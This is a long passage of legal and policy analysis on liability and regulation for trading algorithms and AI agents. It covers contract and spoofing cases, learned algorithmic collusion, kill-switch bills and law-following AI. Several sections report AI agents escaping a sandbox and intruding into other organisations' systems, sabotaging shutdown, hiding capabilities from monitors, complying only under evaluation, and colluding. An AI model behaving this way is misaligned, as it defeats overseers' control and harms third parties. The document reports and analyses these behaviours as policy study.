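The seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose program set a price of about 10 bitcoins per ether when it had too few market prices to work from. The going rate was about 0.04. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoins from the customers' accounts for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake. This defence generally requires that the other side knew of the mistake, or should have known and behaved badly. No human knew about the trades until they were over, so the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal examined what B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer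 would accept such a price, and had set out to exploit this.

The judges found that Boonen had not. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running when offers were scarce and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. B2C2 won its contract claim.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He pointed out that Boonen had realised something was wrong as soon as he saw the trades, and had emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine cancel, since both sides recognised the mistake immediately and nobody else had relied on the trades. His approach seems fairer to the customers, but the majority's rule is more predictable, and Quoine could have protected itself. The trial court listed safeguards Quoine had lacked, such as a price limit on forced purchases.

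### Why this test suits fixed rules

The majority could ask Boonen why he had chosen a price of 10 bitcoins because he had set it himself. A learning program might have arrived at such a price by trial and error, since very high prices are occasionally profitable when offers are scarce. Its programmer would have chosen only the goal and the training method, and could honestly say they had never thought of the price, so under the majority's test the firm would probably keep the money.

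The court relied on B2C2's program being deterministic. It gave two definitions of this as if they were equivalent: the program always produces the same output from the same input, and it cannot develop its own responses. A trained AI model can meet the first definition but not the second. If its owner stops the training and removes any randomness, it will always respond to the same input in the same way, but it will follow a strategy that nobody wrote. The court's test depends on whether a person chose the rule the program follows.

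The trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) expected the law to develop for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers how the law might develop for systems that operate without human involvement. The Court of Appeal's approach helps somewhat because it also considers what the person running the program learns before the trade. A firm that sees its program exploiting other people's mistakes and leaves it running could lose the case, which gives firms a reason not to monitor their programs too closely.

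### How a program's design helped to convict Michael Coscia

The design of Michael Coscia's trading program was evidence of his guilt. Coscia, a commodities trader, hired a programmer to automate a strategy he used for about ten weeks in 2011. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one round in copper futures. The program offered to sell five contracts slightly above the market price, then placed large orders to buy at rising prices. Other traders saw what looked like strong demand, and the five contracts sold. The program then did the same in reverse to buy five contracts back at a lower price, and cancelled the remaining large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia made $1.4 million by repeating it tens of thousands of times.

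American law calls this spoofing, which means placing an order "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone accepts it. Cancellation alone proves little, since high-speed traders cancel about 98 per cent of their orders. The prosecution therefore relied on the program's rules, which cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, when the small orders had gone through, or when somebody began to accept a large one. On the Chicago exchange, other traders accepted 36 per cent of Coscia's small orders but 0.08 per cent of the large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia had wanted something "like a decoy".

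The jury convicted Coscia, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction, finding that the program's cancellation rules clearly indicated an intent to cancel. As in *Quoine*, judges inferred a person's state of mind from a program that had acted too fast for anyone to intervene. Intent can be easier to prove when a program follows fixed rules than when a human trades without a written plan.

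A learning program that taught itself to use decoy orders would leave no such evidence. Its owner might have asked only for profit, like the participants who set a goal and left the cheating to the machine. In that case, the owner would lack the intent the crime requires. Quinn Emanuel reports that the same court ruled in August 2025 that spoofing counts as fraud, but that case also concerned people who allegedly meant to withdraw their orders.

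Lawmakers can restrict deceptive trading without always requiring proof of intent. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give false or misleading signals, and regulators do not always have to prove that anyone intended to mislead. The American statute that bans spoofing also bans reckless disregard for orderly trading at the end of the trading day. Congress could extend the recklessness standard to firms that let a learning program trade without checking whether it has learned to deceive.

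### Programs that learn not to compete

Firms that collude keep prices high by agreeing not to undercut one another. Economists have found that learning programs can reach a similar result without communicating.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms selling competing products. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, to choose one of 15 prices in every round. The programs saw both firms' previous prices but knew nothing about the customers or each other's methods. At first they mostly tried prices at random, and later they mostly chose whichever price had worked best. After each round, a program updated its estimate of how good its choice had been:

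new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the weight given to the latest result, and δ is the value of future profit relative to present profit. Neither parameter is an instruction to cooperate.

The researchers measured collusion on a scale from 0, the profit competing firms would earn, to 100 per cent, the profit of a perfect cartel. The programs typically reached 70 to 90 per cent. If each firm would earn £100 under competition and £150 in a cartel, that range means a profit of £135 to £145. Collusion weakened with more firms but persisted with four.

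The programs' high profits could have come from a failure to learn how to compete, so the researchers tested this by forcing one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which is how human cartels hold together.

### Collusion in a simulated stock market

In simulations by Dou and colleagues, several traders know what an asset is really worth and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. Others trade at random or pay little attention to news about the asset. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders. If the informed traders all buy heavily, the price rises quickly and their advantage disappears. They earn more if they collude by all buying cautiously, but each could then earn even more by buying more than the others.

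The programs learned to trade cautiously in a wide range of conditions and earned more than traders would if they competed with one another. They did so in two ways, depending on the market.

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, the price showed how heavily the informed traders had traded. The programs traded cautiously while price movements were moderate. After a large movement, they all traded aggressively, which reduced everyone's profit and so served as a punishment. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

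When the price revealed less, for example because there was more random trading, the programs colluded through what the paper calls "artificial stupidity". Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average and cautious trading earns 8. If a program trades aggressively and happens to lose 20, it may rate the strategy below 8 and stop using it, so its estimate is never corrected. After a lucky result, the program keeps using the strategy until its estimate returns to normal. Aggressive strategies have more variable results, so the programs are more likely to abandon them. When all the programs do this, they all earn more.

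Other investors lose in both cases, because the market becomes less liquid and prices carry less information.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, requires an agreement. Courts have long allowed competitors to watch and match each other's prices independently. This approach made sense for people, who usually find it hard to sustain collusion without talking to each other, so a law against agreements covered most of the harm. When programs collude without communicating, there is no agreement. In the second case, they are not even responding to one another, so it would be strange to call their behaviour a conspiracy.

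Prosecutors may still find an agreement among the people. If competitors knowingly buy the same program from one supplier to keep prices up, the supplier can act as the hub of a conspiracy. But firms may choose similar programs simply because they are good, and Dou and colleagues think this similarity helps collusion develop.

### Whether real markets behave like the simulations

The columnist Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, rejects the word "collusion" for behaviour without an agreement, and asks, "How can you have wrongdoing without intent?" This is a good objection to punishing anyone, but it does not show that the behaviour is harmless, since other investors get the same bad prices whether or not we call it collusion.

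The simulations give more reason for doubt. Dou and colleagues describe an earlier version of their work as a "proof-of-concept". Their programs all used the same algorithm with the same settings, and each tracked very little information. Real firms use different methods and can change them at any time. A newcomer that traded aggressively might also take the profits the others were giving up.

Dou and colleagues reply that firms have little reason to upgrade, because their competitors would upgrade too and everyone's profit would fall. This argument assumes that each firm will give up an immediate gain for the sake of the group. But a hedge fund that expects to stay ahead for even a few months has good reason to upgrade, and funds spend heavily trying to stay ahead.

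Another difficulty is learning time, because the pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to stabilize. At one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take almost 1,400 years, and customers would change in that time. At one price a second, they would take less than six days, so the objection is weaker for electronic markets. A firm could also train its program in a simulation first, but the program might then learn to cooperate only with the simulated competitor.

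Outside the laboratory, Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. This is consistent with learned collusion, but the researchers had to infer from price changes which stations used the software, and could not see how it worked. No comparable study has shown that learning programs collude in share trading. The simulations are good evidence that collusion can happen, but a poor guide to how common it is.

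A regulator that suspected collusion could copy the economists' test by running the programs in a simulated market, forcing one to compete harder and watching how the others react. It can't test human managers this way. To run the test, the regulator would need access to the programs, which competition authorities can demand in an investigation but would rarely have beforehand.

### Limits, tests and shutdown functions

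Financial regulators require firms to guard against errors in advance, as well as holding people accountable afterwards. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Under the rule, a broker must block orders that exceed its financial limits or look mistaken. It must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, set detailed requirements for testing and monitoring. Firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a problem.

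| Requirement | How it could have helped at Knight | Difficulty with a learning program |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders and positions | Stopped the program once it exceeded the firm's limit | Misses harmful strategies that stay within the limits |
| Testing before use | Revealed that Power Peg no longer stopped | The program may change after the test |
| Shutdown function | Ended the trading within minutes or seconds | Somebody must recognise the harm, or define it in advance |
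| A named person who approves the program | Made someone responsible for checking all eight servers | That person may not know what the program will learn |

Limits are the most robust of these controls because they don't depend on understanding the program. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. A working limit would contain a learning program just as well. But it wouldn't prevent learned collusion, because limits only stop excessive trading and the colluding programs in the simulations trade too little.

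Testing is harder to adapt to programs that learn while trading. European rules require a designated person to authorise a new trading algorithm or any substantial update, but these programs update themselves continually, so nobody can authorise each change. A firm could instead freeze the program after testing and treat every round of retraining as a new release. It would lose some of the benefit of learning, but it would know which version it had approved.

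Shutdown functions have a drawback that appears only when many firms use them. On 6 May 2010, many trading systems paused automatically when prices moved too far. This was prudent for each firm, but it removed buyers from the market just when sellers needed them. Regulators therefore have to consider the effect of many safeguards triggering at once, which no single firm's manager can control.

### Senior managers who must answer

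Knight's chief executive signed the required certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure, but certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as a violation by the firm, although it accepted that the wording was accidental. The chief executive had relied on reports from eight senior employees, who all believed that Knight was complying. Requiring a signature makes it clear whom to ask about a failure, but does not ensure that the signer knows about problems like the one with the eighth server.

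Britain goes further with its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016. Banks must state which senior manager is responsible for each important part of the business. If something goes wrong there, a regulator can fine that manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. Firms must also certify every year that the people who approve trading algorithms are fit for the job.

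In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that a key supplier was ready. His fine was much smaller than the bank's, but he could not pass it on to the shareholders.

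A senior manager can be held liable only for their own failures, like the individual whom a self-driving company must nominate in Britain. A manager who took every reasonable step is not liable, even if a program that learns then causes serious harm.

### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

In an April 2025 report on AI in the financial system, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a trading model might learn that it makes more money in a crisis, and then act to make a crisis more likely. It also warned that models could collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending it or knowing about it. The committee was describing what more advanced AI could do, and did not claim that any of this had happened.

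American regulators were moving away from special rules for AI. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, had warned about machines cooperating without human input. In June 2025 the commission withdrew a 2023 proposal on how brokers and advisers use predictive technology with their customers. The market access rule stayed in force and applies whether an order comes from a person, a fixed program or an AI agent.

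In December 2025 FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, listed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report, including that they might act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended. It suggested that firms consider when to keep a person in the loop, how to restrict what agents can do and how to record their actions. Human approval is realistic for an agent that opens accounts or drafts advice, but for one that trades 1,500 times a second, only the restrictions and records are useful.

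Singapore's financial regulator proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risks, including risks from AI agents. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see how AI developed. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of 2026 how much senior managers must understand about the AI systems they are responsible for. Few managers could approve a trading program that keeps learning if the reasonable steps expected of them include being able to predict its strategy. But if position limits and a shutdown function are enough, a manager could meet the standard while the program learned to collude.

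## Rules aimed at the AI system itself

If a trading program learns to collude even though its manager took every reasonable step to prevent it, suing the manager would be unfair and would not change the program. Several proposals therefore start from the AI system. They address who must be able to switch it off, whether it should have legal duties of its own, and whether it should own money that a court could pay to people it harms. Some only give people new instructions. Others would make the system itself answerable, which supporters of the human accountability view consider unnecessary.

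### Why California's law missed the OpenAI intrusion

California already had an incident-reporting law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Since 1 January 2026, it has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. When a company does have to report an incident, it sends the report to the state and does not have to tell the public.

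The harm threshold spares officials many trivial reports. The exclusion protects thorough testing, because a company that tries hard to make a model misbehave will often succeed, and having to report every success would discourage it from trying. But together the two limits leave out near misses, which give the best warning of worse accidents. A better rule would exempt misbehaviour that stays inside the test environment and require a report whenever a model enters somebody else's system, even if it does no damage. Victims can't be relied on to report these intrusions, since two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed.

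### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a stronger proposal in July 2026, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off particular users and shut it down completely. The company would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days.

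After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take action proportionate to the danger. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

The bill counts an incident as serious if a system's unintended conduct kills ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also covers some events that hurt nobody, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding a capability from its monitors or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. This would let the government act before there was anyone to compensate, which is a large advantage over liability in the case of a catastrophe that leaves no one to sue.

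The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) presents the intrusion as proof that the country needs such safeguards. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the intrusion was part of a test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. One of the models was also unreleased, and it is unclear whether the bill would cover such a model.

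The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The larger fine would soon ruin a company that earned $500 million a year from its models, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could pay the fine and keep the model running. The bill therefore lets the attorney general ask a court to intervene.

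A shutdown order also reaches only the copies that a company controls, not those that other people have downloaded. A sudden shutdown can also do harm, for example at a hospital that depends on the model. The bill directs the department to consider this risk and lists milder measures, such as moving users to an earlier version of the model.

The government already has some power to restrict a model. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But export controls do not require a company to build a working off switch. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill switch bill, and Congress had no timetable for voting on it (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).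 In late November, Representative Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, still hoped to pass the House bill before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Audits, licences and lists of agents

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before releasing a model, as a drug company does before selling a medicine. Congress has been considering a milder approach. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. The bill introduces one part of their longer draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the government would license the auditors under that draft, and they would check whether developers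 had met the transparency requirements. A developer could in principle pass such an audit by accurately describing a danger it had done little to address.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler focus more on the organisations that use agents. They introduced their Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The bill would give the standards agency NIST a year to write standards for using agents securely. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* lists what these would cover, including tamper-proof logs and a continuous, machine-readable inventory of every agent an organisation runs. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Senator Mark Warner has proposed independent bodies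 to vet the companies that sell agents.

| Rule | What a company must do | Which test it helps most | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Tell the authorities when a system behaves dangerously | Taking care, because other companies can fix the same fault | Pays nobody |
| Shutdown powers | Keep a working off switch and use it when ordered | Preventing harm that money cannot repair | Misses copies that other people have downloaded |
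| Audits and licences | Let outsiders check a system, or get permission to release it | Preventing harm that money cannot repair | Misses dangers that do not appear in tests |
| Inventories and logs | Know which agents are running and record what they do | Compensation, because victims can find out who harmed them | Does not help if the defendant has no money |

None of these rules makes it fair to blame someone for an accident nobody could have foreseen. But they create duties that people can knowingly break, as Cruise's incomplete crash report showed. All of them depend on people to comply, and none replaces a victim's claim for damages. They are therefore a reason not to rely on liability alone, but not a reason to stop regulating people.

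### An AI system that refuses to break the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law put duties on AI agents themselves by treating them as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. The proposal is mainly about future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. Such an agent would have to obey at least the most important laws, such as the core of criminal and constitutional law. Its developer would have to build it to refuse unlawful orders and to avoid unlawful means of carrying out lawful ones.

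Human employees have no duty to obey an illegal order and can go to prison for obeying one, so an employer who wants to commit fraud has to find people willing to take that risk. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that AI agents could remove this obstacle. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its user loyally and breaks the law whenever it expects to get away with it. They say that a knife is not to blame for a stabbing, but that if a knife could recognise a murder and retract its blade, the law could reasonably require it to do so.

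Rules aimed at the AI system itself would help most when people ask for a result and leave the method open. In the experiments on delegated cheating, an agent that refused to lie would have stopped the cheating without anyone having to prove what the participants intended. Such rules might also have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, if the agent had recognised that the servers belonged to someone else.

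Requiring AI agents to obey the law would not have prevented the woman from losing her house, because an agent designed to obey the law can still mistake one person for another. It also would not prevent harm that the law allows. For example, trading programs could still learn to collude without an agreement, because American cartel law prohibits collusion only when there is one.

The law usually places duties on people or companies, but Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a precedent in Spain for placing them on entities without legal personality. For example, an inheritance that nobody has yet accepted can owe tax there, though a person still has to file the return and pay.

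### Actual duties or a comparison with people

The law could more simply treat an AI system as having acted unlawfully whenever a person who did the same thing would have broken the law. This would require no new legal category. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the "Fictive Approach" and concedes that it has advantages. People already talk this way about the King of England, who is immune from prosecution but can still act in ways that would be illegal for anyone else.

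O'Keefe prefers actual duties, mainly because AI systems can do things that no person can. An agent might talk to hundreds of people at once, copy itself, divide a task among the copies, then erase its memory. A jury would struggle to decide whether a person who did all that would have been careless. Comparing an agent to a person also fails when a law is written specifically for AI. If a statute forbade agents to copy themselves without permission, no human could break it, so there would be no human violation to use as a comparison.

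Actual duties would also solve the problem of the visitor with the broken wrist, because an agent with a duty of care could commit a wrong that the lift company would have to pay for.

These are good reasons to want more than a loose analogy, but they don't prove that the duty has to belong to the machine. A legislature could forbid companies to run agents that copy themselves. It could also make the lift company pay whenever its agent misses a report that a reasonable clerk would have caught. Either rule would achieve the same result as a duty on the agent, and legislators wouldn't have to decide what kind of thing an agent is. Placing actual duties on agents would be more convenient if legislators expected to write hundreds of such rules, because they could apply whole areas of existing law at once.

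Criminal law also raises the question of whether an agent can intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could treat an agent as knowing any information it was given, and could use its written reasoning as evidence of its purpose. They concede that this reasoning may not show how the model reached its decision. Their simplest answer avoids the question of intent, because an agent that never makes a false statement to obtain someone's property cannot commit that kind of deception, whatever its mental state. This works well as an instruction to a developer, but it does not help a prosecutor who has to prove that a person at the company had a guilty mind.

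### Vague laws and too much obedience

Older plans for law-abiding machines assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Language models can read the law directly, and they have become much better at it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. They also discuss a study of how people and models judge negligence. Human jurors gave more weight to whether a precaution was common than to its cost or effectiveness, and so did the models. Such a model may predict a jury's verdict well and still depart from the Hand formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent.

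A more capable model does not remove the difficulty, because the law is often unsettled. Suppose agents receive 1,000 instructions that each have a 20 per cent chance of being unlawful. Refusing them all would prevent about 200 unlawful acts and block about 800 lawful ones. That may be right for instructions to fire a weapon, but it would be absurd for instructions to send a rent reminder. O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect perfect obedience to every law, and they leave open how much legal risk an agent should take.

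O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could predict what a court would decide. The prediction would have to exclude the chance of bribing the judge or hiding the evidence, since neither makes an act lawful. But some questions, particularly about the powers of government, may never reach a court. And if every agent followed the latest ruling, a single judge could change the behaviour of millions of agents overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues would send such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

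Participants at the workshop also worried about enforcing laws too strictly. Most drivers support speed limits but would resent a car that never let them exceed one. Legislators write some rules expecting officials to enforce them selectively, so an agent that always obeyed those rules could make them much harsher than intended.

Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* rejects all such designs, arguing that nobody can foresee enough to write a framework for AI agents from scratch. It would rely on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, and let courts develop that law case by case. This is sensible for ordinary disputes over contracts and money, where courts can correct a bad rule before it does much damage. It works poorly for irreversible harms, because courts would hear the first case only after the harm had happened.

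### Who would make the agent comply

The enforcement methods in *Law-Following AI* are aimed mostly at people, because an agent that owns nothing cannot pay a fine. A statute could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or make companies strictly liable for deploying agents that don't. Courts could let people cancel contracts that a lawbreaking agent had tricked them into. Some participants at the workshop feared that talk of an agent's duties would distract from its developer. Overlooking the developer would be a mistake, since the developer has to make the agent obey the law.

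O'Keefe and colleagues make their strongest case about AI agents that work for the government. Officials are often immune from lawsuits, and when they aren't, taxpayers usually cover the damages, so liability is a weak deterrent against abuse by the state. An AI agent that refused to carry out an unlawful arrest or search would prevent harm for which the victim might never be compensated. O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to test such agents before using them, but are unsure how much testing to require of private companies.

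Testing may not reliably show whether an agent will follow the law. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during evaluation but breaks it when supervision weakens. A human official can pretend too, but one dishonest official is a smaller problem than a fault in every copy of a model. A government that relied on law-following agents would still need people to check the agents' actions.

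The proposal helps promote care and prevent harm that money cannot repair. It could also help a victim whose lawsuit depends on showing that the agent did wrong. It does not itself compensate anyone, and it is presented as an addition to human liability.

### A robot that pays its own damages

Legal personality would go further than duties, because a legal person can own property, which a court can take to pay a victim. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. It suggested this as a long-term option, along with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 Parliament took the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

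Companies show that a legal person needs neither a body nor a mind. But a company has directors whom a court can punish and shareholders who lose money when it fails, while a robot would have only the assets somebody gave it.

Suppose the firm worth $4 million turns its agent into a separate legal person, gives it $50,000 and is no longer liable for what it does. If the agent causes the $10 million loss, the victims receive $50,000 instead of $4 million. The firm also has less reason to be careful. The $60,000 check would halve a 2 per cent annual chance of losing $50,000, which saves $500 a year on average, so the firm would not buy it.

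Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this objection in a 2017 paper, *Of, for, and by the People*. They argued that people would use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability, and that victims would find it hard to hold the artificial persons to account. Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, which governments had set up with its own legal personality. It ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and English courts held that its creditors could not recover the debts from the member states.

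A legislature could prevent this by requiring $10 million of insurance for each agent or by keeping the firm liable as well. Either measure would protect victims, but the agent's legal personhood would add nothing to that protection. British insurers, for example, must pay the victims of self-driving cars, although the cars are not legal persons.

The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws stop an owner from shifting blame to an AI by treating it as a legal person, but there may be a way around them. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then leave it without any human members. Other scholars doubt that this would work. If it did, a ban on AI personhood might not prevent it,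 because the legal person would be the company rather than the AI.

### Agents with no owner

The case for giving an AI system legal personality is stronger when there is no owner to shield from liability. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, every rule that depends on finding a responsible person may fail.

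Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately, so an agent could be sued without being able to vote. They would not try to settle whether the agent is conscious. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an ownerless agent's money or stop its software. The agent would need a fixed legal address, such as an entry in a register, so people could find it.

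Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, read the same history differently. When the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* in 1828, nobody thought the wine had become a person. Suing an object lets a court decide who may have it when the owner is absent or unknown. They also find that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has addressed the question.

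They seem to be right, which weakens the case for legal personality even here. If a court can seize a ship without making it a person, it can seize a computer or a bank account the same way. Prosecutors have already brought cases of this kind against cryptocurrency. The practical obstacles would be the same under either approach. Unlike a ship, which has to enter a port, software can move to a server abroad or keep its money behind a password that no person knows.

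A court can take only what the agent has. An ownerless agent with $3,000 in its account could pay its victims very little, so a compensation fund would help them more. A legislature could also require everyone who launches a self-funding agent to name a successor who will be responsible for it.

Alexander and colleagues are more worried about systems that do not exist yet. The law recognises companies as persons because that is useful, but it recognises human beings because of what they are, and gives them rights such as the right to life and to due process. They call the status humans have legal identity, and tentatively favour it for some very advanced systems. They think treating AI as an object may work for today's disputes over liability, but expect problems once people want to marry robots or leave them money.

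Giving an AI system legal identity does not address who should pay for an accident. It could also conflict with emergency shutdowns. If a system had a right to life and due process, a government could hardly order a company to switch it off first and hear objections afterwards.

### Property rights as a way to keep the peace

In their 2024 paper *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend rights for AI as a way to protect people. They consider powerful systems whose goals conflict with people's. People could switch off such a system, and it could harm them, so each side may have reason to attack first.

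Suppose, for illustration, that each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off with peace. Now suppose the AI system can own property and make contracts that courts enforce, and peaceful trade is worth an extra 2 to each side. Each side now gets 5 from peace, so neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner for 4.

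Trade makes peace possible but does not guarantee it, because each side would still attack if it expected the other to attack. The argument also depends on the two sides being fairly evenly matched. An AI system that could take everything at little risk might gain more from doing so than from a century of trade, and owning property would help it become that strong.

This proposal aims to meet one of the four tests, the one about harms that nobody could compensate. It is the only proposal here that tries to give the system its own reason to cooperate instead of relying mainly on people to make it comply. It does little for the woman who lost her house, since nobody knows whether the agent that harmed her wanted anything that property could buy.

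### Whether punishment could deter an AI system

Punishment deters a person who knows about it, dislikes it and can decide to avoid it. As the workshop report notes, an AI agent that simply does what its user wants has no fear of prison. But fear may not be essential. Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor argued in 2024 that penalties could deter an AI system that deserves no blame, because it can count them as costs. Such a system would break a rule only when

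G > p × F

where G is the gain, p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty.

Suppose a trading program could gain $50,000 by placing deceptive orders, with a 10 per cent chance of detection. A penalty of $400,000 would cost it $40,000 on average, so it would go ahead. A penalty of $600,000 would cost it $60,000 on average, so it would stop. But if it halved the chance of detection, the average cost would fall to $30,000 and the deception would pay again. A system that obeys only because of penalties has a reason to hide what it does, and that makes it an AI henchman. A system built to refuse to place deceptive orders would not weigh the gain against the penalty.

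A penalty would also work only if someone had built the system to avoid it, and a developer who can do that could probably train it to avoid the deception directly. Punishing a system after an accident may change nothing, because a deployed model does not usually learn from a fine unless someone retrains it, and deleting one copy leaves the others running. Fines might work on an agent that lasted for years, pursued its own goals and owned property, much as they work on a company, because it would have something to lose.

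Punishing software would not make blame fairer unless the software could understand what it had done. Punishment might satisfy some people who want a culprit, but a company could then blame its agent to protect its managers, as Danaher feared. A court that wants to stop a harmful agent can order the company to retrain it or switch it off, and punish the managers if they refuse.
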